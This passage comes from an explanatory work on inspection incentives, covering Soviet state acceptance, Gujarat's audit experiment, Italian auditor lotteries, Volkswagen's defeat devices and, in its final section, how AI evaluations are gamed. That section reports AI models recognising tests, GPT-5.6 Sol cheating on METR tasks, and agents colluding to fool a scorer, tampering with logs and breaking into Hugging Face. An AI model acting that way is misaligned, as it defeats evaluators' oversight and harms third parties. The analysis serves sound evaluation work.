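- One workshop with many problems left its parent enterprise and became an "independent" organisation, which put it outside state acceptance.

An inspector who followed these rules could be honest and still pass bad goods. Some of the concessions were probably fair, because officials granted them to enterprises with worn-out machinery or uninspected suppliers. But the concessions made the figures harder to interpret. If the Vitebsk inspectors stopped counting certain defects, rejections at the factory would fall immediately even if the televisions stayed the same. Rejections at the workshop that became independent would no longer appear in the statistics.

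*Pravda* published a complaint from N. Kalashnikova, a Moscow woman who had saved for three years to buy a colour television made in Voronezh. It rocked on the table because its legs were different lengths, and the screen went blank after an hour and a half. In the box she found a certificate with the OTK's mark and a state inspection stamp next to it. A customer could not tell whether an inspector had missed the faults, someone had talked him into ignoring them, or the stamp had come from another set.

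Stories like hers became rarer, but newspapers were also publishing less about state acceptance in general. The CIA counted articles devoted to the subject in ten Soviet newspapers. The count fell from 22 in March to seven in June in the four national papers, and from 17 in February to six in June in the six regional ones. Reports of evasion may have become rarer by the summer simply because editors had lost interest or had orders to drop the subject.

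### Expansion and abandonment

The government responded to the mixed results by planning to expand the system. In January 1988 it was due to cover another 727 enterprises, including the first in food processing and construction, which would bring the total to nearly 2,300. Almost half of the new enterprises supplied factories already under state acceptance.

Nikitin wrote in May 1988 that Gosstandart had put some of its inspectors in the wrong places. State acceptance covered only a seventh of output in his region. It had inspectors at a fertiliser producer that was among the best in its branch, and at a maker of low-temperature equipment whose products he considered equal to the best in the world. A machine-tool plant and a crane plant with serious quality problems had none. Choosing flagship factories let the government cover a large share of output with few teams of inspectors, but it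 also put some of those teams in factories with the fewest defects to find.

Many of Gorbachev's supporters disliked the system from the start. Reform economists thought buyers should judge quality by choosing what to buy, and more inspectors would only mean more bureaucracy. At a public lecture in March 1987, an economic journalist called gospriyomka "the greatest retreat from restructuring to date", and the audience applauded. Georgy Kolmogorov, who headed Gosstandart, accepted that the market should eventually regulate quality in most cases, but he wanted to keep state acceptance for monopolies, whose customers could not go elsewhere.

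Officials were still assessing state acceptance in the summer of 1988. A *Pravda Ukrainy* article that July, listed in JPRS's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1988), covered its problems and successes in Ukraine. By November 1989 the government's quality control chief, V. V. Sychev, had vowed to dismantle the system, according to the translators' headline for his article in JPRS's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1990). Another headline in the same issue refers to the system's failure to improve quality. The organisation that had run state acceptance ceased to exist when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

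### Civilian and military acceptance compared

Gospriyomka inspectors, like the army's agents, did not depend on the factory director for their jobs. A lack of formal independence therefore does not explain why the civilian system ended so soon while the military one lasted for decades.

The military agent worked for the buyer, a powerful army. Harrison and Simonov describe military acceptance as a way to contain fierce conflicts of interest between the army and industry. The gospriyomka inspector was supposed to protect millions of shoppers, farms and factories, who could write to a newspaper but had no say over the inspector's career. The inspector answered to a government that also wanted more output. In June 1987, Gorbachev insisted that nobody was releasing the country from the goals of its five-year plan.

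This difference also made some evasions easier. An arms factory usually needed the military agent's signature to report tanks it had not built, but a bicycle factory could bypass the inspector because it delivered to a shop, which was a separate organisation. Soviet shops were short of many goods, so a shop manager with empty shelves had little reason to ask for the inspector's stamp.

Suppliers were a second difficulty. A factory can't make a reliable motor from bad wire, however strict the final inspection is. Markosyan complained that suppliers outside the system still worked in the old way and delivered late. His enterprise had to take on more staff to check deliveries. In a survey in the same journal, factory directors had already named their lack of influence over suppliers as a weakness of an earlier quality programme.

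Some gospriyomka inspectors began to check and reject incoming materials, as military representatives did at defence plants. The CIA thought this could create "pockets of quality" in civilian industry, but warned that suppliers might send the rejected goods to factories that had no inspectors. The figures for the inspected factories would then improve while other factories received worse materials, and the average quality of Soviet goods might not change. Bringing suppliers into the system in 1988 was a sensible response, but the same problem could arise with those suppliers' own suppliers.

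Arms factories could deal with this problem because they had priority for materials. If the army refused a batch because of bad steel, the factory had a fair chance of getting better steel. A civilian factory often had to use what it received or make nothing. The army could be a demanding customer partly because other customers took what it did not want.

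## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

Most private companies that need an audit choose and pay their own auditor, unlike Soviet arms factories, which could not choose their military inspectors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market for outside audits in which someone else hired the auditor. They had tested an alternative in Gujarat, a state in western India, by changing the way about half of a group of polluting factories got their environmental auditors. Auditors at those factories then gave far fewer false passes, and the dirtiest of the factories polluted less.

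### The audit market in Gujarat

Gujarat has about 5 per cent of India's people and 19 per cent of its manufacturing output. In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump effluent in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The state's High Court responded by ordering plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had about 20,000 plants to watch and too few staff to inspect them all.

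An audit team was supposed to visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sample its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the board. The court had added several safeguards. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and every team had to renew its certificate every two years. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose that certificate, and its reports for other plants would become void.

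The prices suggest that many auditors did not do the work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Plants that disclosed the price reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees. Honest sampling and laboratory analysis cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.

The safeguards did little because the plant still chose the auditor and nobody checked the readings. Auditors had to leave a plant after three years, but one known for leniency could expect work from another. An auditor could be decertified only if somebody discovered that a report was false, and the board gave the reports only a cursory review because it thought the audits too unreliable to use. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the board never acted on the reports. The court refused in 2010 and told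 the board to put the data to "meaningful use", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system. After removing plants that turned out to be exempt from audits, they had 473, of which 233 were in the treatment group and 240 in the control group. The control plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors. For the treatment plants, the researchers made four changes:

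- They drew an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the average cost of an honest audit and left a small profit.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. These colleges were not eligible to audit the plants themselves.
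- In the second year, they paid auditors according to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score an auditor's accuracy, the researchers took the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the back-check reading, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they varied. They then averaged the results. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average, though individual readings could still differ if errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

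Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked some control plants too. They did not warn the auditors or give the results to the board, so these back-checks show how auditors behaved under the old system.

### Too many readings just below the limit

Plants could legally emit up to 150 milligrams of suspended particles per cubic metre of chimney gas. In the control group, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within this limit. They reported 73 per cent in a narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit.

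This kind of bunching is a warning sign, and a principal can spot it without repeating any measurements. But it can also have innocent causes. Plants may cut their emissions just enough to comply, or officials may have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, independent measurements should show the same cluster. The back-checks instead found only 19 per cent of the control plants in the band and 59 per cent above the limit.

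The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Reporting a clean plant as barely legal did not benefit the plant, so some auditors probably skipped the measurement and wrote down a number that would not attract attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 84 per cent of readings at control plants were within the legal limits, while back-checks found 56 per cent. From this difference, the researchers estimate that 29 per cent of all readings were falsely reported as compliant. False compliance was about 80 per cent lower in the treatment group.

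We can also estimate a rough detection rate from these results if we assume that the back-checks were correct and that auditors never failed a reading within the limit.

| Readings late in the second year | Over the limit in the back-check | Over the limit in the audit | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 44.3% | 15.5% | 35% |
| New system | 38.5% | 33.1% | 86% |

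The share of readings that auditors reported as over the limit doubled, although the treatment plants were, if anything, slightly cleaner. A regulator who saw only the audit reports would have concluded that the plants were much dirtier.

False reporting by auditors may not explain the whole 29 per cent. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when a back-check would happen, so some could have switched on their pollution controls for the audit. But plants in the treatment group also knew their audit dates and had more reason to prepare, so advance notice cannot explain why the gap was so much smaller in that group.

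### The same auditors under both systems

The new system might have attracted more honest auditors without changing anyone's behaviour. The researchers could test this because some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked in both groups at the same time.

Over the two years, readings from treatment plants were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance than readings from control plants. Within the same audit firm, the gap between the two systems was 18 points, so an influx of better auditors cannot explain the result. The extra income alone cannot explain it either, since firms could have spent it on careful work in both groups.

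The direct measure of accuracy, the auditor's reading minus the back-check, is less conclusive. Control auditors under-reported pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system reduced this by 0.21 standard deviations. Within the same firms, the estimated reduction was 0.15, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The comparison is strong evidence that firms reported more pollution under the new rules, but weaker evidence of how much more accurate each firm became.

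### Which change did the work

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The researchers also doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, back-checks would have to outweigh the business that auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Honest work added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000 rupees.

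There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus affected auditors' reports. Reported pollution in the treatment group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. The control group had no such jump. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that affected only treatment plants at the start of the year could have caused the jump.

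Back-checks may also have made reporting more accurate. After the researchers began checking control plants, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at control plants. They may have realised that checks were now possible there too.

### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A fall of that size in the oxygen demand of wastewater, a common measure of organic pollution, would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30.

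Even so, the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The improvement came from plants so far over the limit that they could cut their pollution a great deal and still break the law. The average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

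The board's penalties help explain this pattern, because they meant that honest audits gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up but gave moderate polluters very little. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit.

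The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but the cost estimate left out part of what plants spent on cutting pollution. They also warned that two years might be too short to judge the reform, because the back-checkers could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which came in 2015. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, said the state would assign auditors at random and double-check their work. New software assigned the auditors, and plants paid a fixed price.

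By 2019, according to 3ie, the board's officials were still only reading the audit reports at their desks, and nobody was double-checking them by repeating the measurements at the plants. A former official said the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie thought a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might be the reason.

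India's national auditor, the CAG, later examined audit reports from 26 large industrial sites for 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that the readings in these reports did not match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors, at plants that had them. Only six reports calculated the total pollution a site emitted, and five of those totals were wrong. The CAG did not report whether the auditors' readings were usually too low, so the mismatches could reflect leniency, carelessness or ordinary variation. The audit reports were not public, so outsiders could not check the readings for bunching.

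Pollution boards in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but changed nothing. In August 2025, the national government issued rules for environmental audits across India, under which the authorities assign registered auditors at random (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, argued that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

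### A lottery for town auditors in Italy

Italy tried random assignment on a much larger scale. Until 2012, mayors in effect chose the accountants who audited their towns' budgets. Worried about local debts, the government replaced this with a lottery, but each town switched only when its current auditor's three-year term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that had already switched with towns that had not, in a sample of 5,603.

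The lottery broke many of the auditors' local ties. Before it, 31 per cent of auditors lived in the town they audited, and 57 per cent got a second term. Afterwards both figures were about 1 per cent. Towns increased their debt repayments by 9 per cent and their budget surpluses by 8 per cent without cutting spending. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20 per cent, apparently because towns got better at finding owners who had not been paying.

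The Italian reform isolates the effect of assignment better than Gujarat's does, because it did not add back-checks or change the rules on auditors' pay. But it also brought thousands of new auditors into the pool, and they accounted for most of the improvement in small towns. Finances also improved in larger towns, where the law required auditors with previous municipal experience, so new auditors cannot explain all of the improvement.

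Vannutelli also found larger effects in towns whose last chosen auditor was in a first term. Those auditors could still hope for reappointment, while auditors in their second term had less reason to please the mayor. The repeat-business formula would predict this, although she called the evidence only suggestive. Her main results concern towns' finances, so they cannot show how truthful the audit reports became.

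The reform proved hard to keep. In December 2019, large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Emissions tests for cars

In many places private garages test vehicle emissions, and motorists can easily switch garages, whereas a plant in Gujarat might hire one auditor a year. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs and therefore wants a pass, but the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage does the test.

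*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose customers after failing their car. The state restricted what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete. The study was observational, so areas with more competition may have differed in other ways, but the loss of customers supports the idea that drivers punished strict garages.

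Competition normally encourages a business to give its customers what they want. When an inspector's customer wants a pass and someone else bears the harm, more competition among inspectors can lower inspection standards.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women. European law required an outside body to certify its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind.

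A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017. TÜV had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, but had not tested the implants or examined PIP's business records. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

The court held that the law then in force did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Whether TÜV owed patients compensation depended on national law, and French courts later reached different conclusions.

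The case does not prove that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep its business. PIP's founder admitted that staff had hidden the industrial silicone from the inspectors, and an inspector paid by the state could also have missed it on an announced visit. But a certifier that depended on manufacturers for work had little commercial reason to do more than the law required. Inspectors assigned at random would have found just as little if PIP still knew when they were coming.

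### The case for letting clients pay

One serious defence of client-paid auditing is that auditors depend on their credibility, so one exposed false report can damage all their other business. Suppose, as in the earlier example of repeat business, that a lenient report protects $900,000 of future profit from one client. If the auditor has 100 clients worth $1.8 million each and would lose half of them after a scandal, exposure would cost it $90 million. Leniency is then profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 1 per cent. A large auditor may therefore be harder to corrupt than a small one.

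This argument has some support even in Gujarat. In a companion study, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also thought that markets with only a few large auditors gave better incentives than Gujarat's, but noted that such markets in the United States had still failed to keep reporting reliable without oversight by a regulator.

Reputation keeps auditors honest only if people can find out which reports were false and those who choose the auditor value accuracy. Nobody re-measured pollution under Gujarat's old system, so the chance of exposure was close to zero. A garage that inspects vehicles could gain customers by being known for leniency. Reputation is likely to work better when investors or buyers read the report, suffer if it is wrong, and can refuse to deal with a company whose auditor they distrust.

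Liability also makes a false report more expensive for the certifier, but patients may first have to spend years establishing what the certifier was supposed to check, as they did in the PIP breast implant litigation.

One argument for letting companies choose their auditors is that a company knows which auditor understands its business, and keeping that auditor avoids losing knowledge through rotation. Vannutelli found that random assignment helped more when the auditor had more expertise, so a lottery that ignores skill could lose some of the benefit. Italy limited this problem by requiring auditors of larger towns to have more experience. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need a long time to learn a client's books. Both measures preserve expertise without letting the client choose or dismiss its auditor.

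## How developers and AI systems game the measure

An honest inspector can still give a false pass if the producer, or the product itself, can work out what the test measures. Northgate's engineers got hold of their inspector's 50 requests, and random assignment and a fixed fee would not have helped that inspector.

### Goodhart's law

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's observation, the origin of Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. A test score predicts quality because good products usually score higher than bad ones, but tuning products to the test weakens that link.

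A simple model shows how:

score = quality + error

Error here means anything that moves the score without moving quality, such as lucky questions, faulty marking or practice on the test itself. Suppose that quality varies between AI models with a standard deviation of 3 points and error with a standard deviation of 4, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves. For a model with a given score, the average error is

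(score − average score) × 4² / (3² + 4²)

Error accounts for 64 per cent of a model's distance above the average score. If a buyer picks a model that scores 5 points above average, 1.8 of those points reflect better quality and 3.2 are error. If a stricter buyer requires a score 15 points above average, the split is 5.4 and 9.6. The stricter buyer still gets a better model, but the score overstates its quality by three times as much.

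Suppose a developer has ten weeks before the test. A week of real safety work raises both quality and the score by one point. A week of practice for this particular test raises the score by three points but doesn't raise quality. A developer who cares only about the score will practise for all ten weeks and gain 30 points without improving quality. If only some developers do this, the ranking will mostly show who practised.

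### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Developers train AI models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include a test's questions and answers even if nobody planned it. Researchers call this contamination. A prominent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it. It passes if its own fix satisfies automated checks that it is not shown.

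OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to stop using the set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems audited. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the problem description never mentioned, such as the name of a function. Other tests checked for features that the model had not been asked to build.

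That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the set. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. A model can score higher than its ability warrants if it has memorised the hidden requirements. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a later release of the software, which contained the option that the checks required. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, so the comparison doesn't prove that memorisation produced the rise, but contamination affecting only 31 problems would have been enough.

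OpenAI also used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of the problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description, which shows that they had been trained on part of the test. OpenAI found evidence that models did better on problems they had been trained on, but it gives no estimate of how much this raised their scores.

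OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation in July. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the test was broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share may be higher.

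The faults included overly strict checks and vague or misleading instructions, which fail good solutions, and checks that cover too little, which let incomplete ones pass. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80 per cent, at least 10 per cent of the tasks are broken ones that it passed anyway. Checks that cover too little can explain at most about two-thirds of these passes, on either the engineers' count or the agents'. The model must have passed the rest by guessing well, by luck or from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

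The usual countermeasure is to use secret or fresh questions. An inspector can give a model a set of old questions and a new set of equal difficulty, and treat the gap between the two scores as an estimate of the gaming. But with 300 questions in each set and scores of around 80 per cent, chance alone can produce a gap of 6 points, so small amounts of gaming are hard to detect. It is also hard to be sure that the two sets are equally difficult.

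Fresh questions are expensive. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers mark by hand, an approach it calls "resource-intensive". Questions also don't stay secret for long, because an inspector who tests a model on the developer's computers has to send them there. Secrecy can also hide a test's faults. In the two audits, it took teams of engineers to find the faults in tests that anyone could read, and a secret test with the same faults might go on failing good products for years.

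### Choosing the best of many attempts

A developer can also gain from measurement error by entering several times and keeping the best result. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two unnamed AI models a question and vote for the better answer. Its operators use the votes to score each model, and developers like to advertise a place at the top of the ranking.

Singh and colleagues examined records of two million of these contests. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025.

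Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good. Each score still contains some error, because each version meets a limited number of voters, and the developer picks the highest. With bell-curve errors, the best of 27 will on average be about two standard errors too high. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score.)

| Equal versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 5 points | Excess if it is 10 points |
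|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

The two sides disagree about the size of the error. Some of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site, and they submitted the same model twice without saying so. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with margins of about ±20 points, which suggests a standard error of about 10. Four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the margins overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but such noise helps a developer with 27 entries because each entry is another chance at a high score.

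Arena estimates that picking the best of 50 entries with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points. That implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points from 27 entries. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, of 50 to 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on that simulation, Arena objects that the researchers let the versions differ in true quality and chose the size of the differences themselves. A ranking is meant to identify the better version when one really is better.

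This objection is reasonable, but "better" here means better at pleasing the site's voters. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the arena. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the training had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that an AI model marks ArenaHard, so the result doesn't measure gains with human voters. It does show that a developer can make a model much better at one style of question without making it much better in general.

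Arena also argued that the excess fades as new votes come in. This is arithmetically correct, but the excess may fade slowly. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. If Arena adds those votes to 3,000 from before the release, the score keeps 60 per cent of its original excess. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the excess completely, but the score would be less precise until enough new votes came in.

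Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every result permanently and to cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three at a time. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address developers picking their highest score and quietly withdrawing the others. With a register of all attempts, readers can correct for this selection themselves. The US government's disclosure rule serves a similar purpose for goods that an inspector has already rejected.

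Registration limits developers' freedom somewhat, because it exposes products they may never release and discourages them from trying risky ideas. It can also push selection into private testing, where a developer could run its own imitation of the test on 27 versions and register only the winner. Registration fails completely if a producer can bypass it, as Soviet factories bypassed inspection by shipping goods after the inspectors had gone home. For a safety test, an inspector could draw new requests after the developer has named its final version. This would stop the developer from choosing the version that was luckiest in the inspector's test, though it could still choose the one that did best in its own trials.

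### Products that behave differently under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the most notorious case of a product that detected its test. From model year 2009 to 2016, the company sold about 590,000 cars in the United States with software that kept emissions within legal limits only in the laboratory. American regulators tested cars on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulators' notice, which lists steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running among the signs the software used to detect a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and aggravate asthma. Devices that switch off emission controls outside the test, called defeat devices, are illegal.

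Routine emissions checks could not find Volkswagen's defeat devices. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a note for the US Congress, that manufacturers had to retest cars after production and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Neither programme found a problem. The EPA's staff had no stake in the cars passing, and repeating the same test more often would not have helped them find the devices.

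The discovery came from a study with a different aim. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily on the road. It hired researchers at West Virginia University to fit portable measuring equipment to three diesels sold in America and drive them. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, the researchers drove the cars over several routes in California and took one nearly 4,000 kilometres. They also tested two of the three on rollers in the state regulator's laboratory. The university's team, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), put the award for the work at about $69,000.

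WVU Today (2015) reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, met the limit. Without the BMW's result, Volkswagen could have argued more plausibly that no diesel could meet the limit in real traffic.

Even then, the gap between road and laboratory results did not prove cheating, because road tests are less controlled and hills, weather and traffic all affect emissions. Yacobucci noted that the ICCT had found other makers' diesels over the limit in real use, though at the time only Volkswagen was accused of using a defeat device. Volkswagen exploited this doubt for about 18 months by giving regulators innocent technical explanations. It admitted using a defeat device in September 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

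The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency added screening for defeat devices to its programme after Volkswagen was caught. Volkswagen also had to agree to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to detect its violations. The principle is to compare test results with performance in the field, preferably by a method the producer cannot predict.

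AI models can tell tests from ordinary use without being programmed to do so. Test questions are often artificially neat, and a model trained on a lot of text about AI testing may notice this. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR did not report how often this occurred. A rate based on the model's written reasoning would probably be too low, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

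Recognising a test weakens it only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 in ordinary use, but recognises nine test requests in ten and answers those without fail safely. The inspector would measure a failure rate of about one in 10,000. Under the zero-failure rule, a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean trials. This chatbot would pass that test about 74 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent if it could not recognise the test. The inspector would need about 30,000 trials to bring the pass rate back down to 5 per cent, and no number would be enough if the chatbot recognised every test request.

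An inspector can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by changing only the cues that make a prompt look like one. The same dangerous request could appear once in a tidy exam format and once inside a long, messy conversation like those real users have. If the model refuses in the first setting and helps in the second, its test score is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. But the danger may also be harder to recognise in the messy version, so one such difference is weak evidence that the model recognised the test. For comparison, the inspector would want to see whether format changes that don't affect how test-like the prompt looks produce the same difference.

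The equivalent of driving the car on the road is to look at what the model does for its actual users. The West Virginia researchers tested cars, which anyone can buy or hire, but users' conversations are private and the developer holds them. Dangerous requests are also rare, so an inspector might have to read a very large number of conversations to find a few useful examples.

### When the system itself cheats

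In the Volkswagen case, engineers programmed the cars to cheat. An AI system that can write programs and use a computer may find a way to get a high score without being told how. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. By this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up.

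METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
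| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Each choice has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It may also bias the result upwards if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals.

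How an acceptance test should score runs in which the model cheats depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that its model is too weak to complete a dangerous project, counting every cheat as a failure favours the developer, since a person with bad intentions would not care whether the model cheated. If the developer claims that its model follows the rules it is given, each run with cheating is itself a failure, and the time horizon is irrelevant.

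A test can also cause harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill marked by an automated scorer. METR and Redwood Research investigated. Their main finding on the cause, quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, was that the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to get the scorer to accept solutions to "impossible" challenges, which took up much of their discussion. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer operated.

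Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a general method of cheating within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept the results, including by trying to tamper with logs. Impossible challenges probably made this more likely, because agents under pressure to pass them had no honest way to do so. The faulty checks in the coding tests create a similar pressure on a smaller scale.

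The main countermeasure is to read the transcripts, which record what the system did and, where available, its written reasoning. From the score alone, METR would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was far more capable than it probably was. But reviewing transcripts is slow and imperfect. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of these but wrongly flag 5 per cent of the honest runs. They will flag 90 cheating runs and 45 honest ones, so a third of the flagged runs will be honest, and ten cheating runs will still count as successes. If those ten fall among the few very long tasks, they can badly distort the estimate of the model's capability.

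Reading transcripts also costs money. OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack access to its models, and they used an estimated $400,000 worth, presumably mostly to have AI systems read the records. Outside testers also need the transcripts themselves, which not every developer provides.

Goodhart's law applies to the transcripts too. If a developer trains a model not to write down plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing them down. METR therefore approved of OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning.

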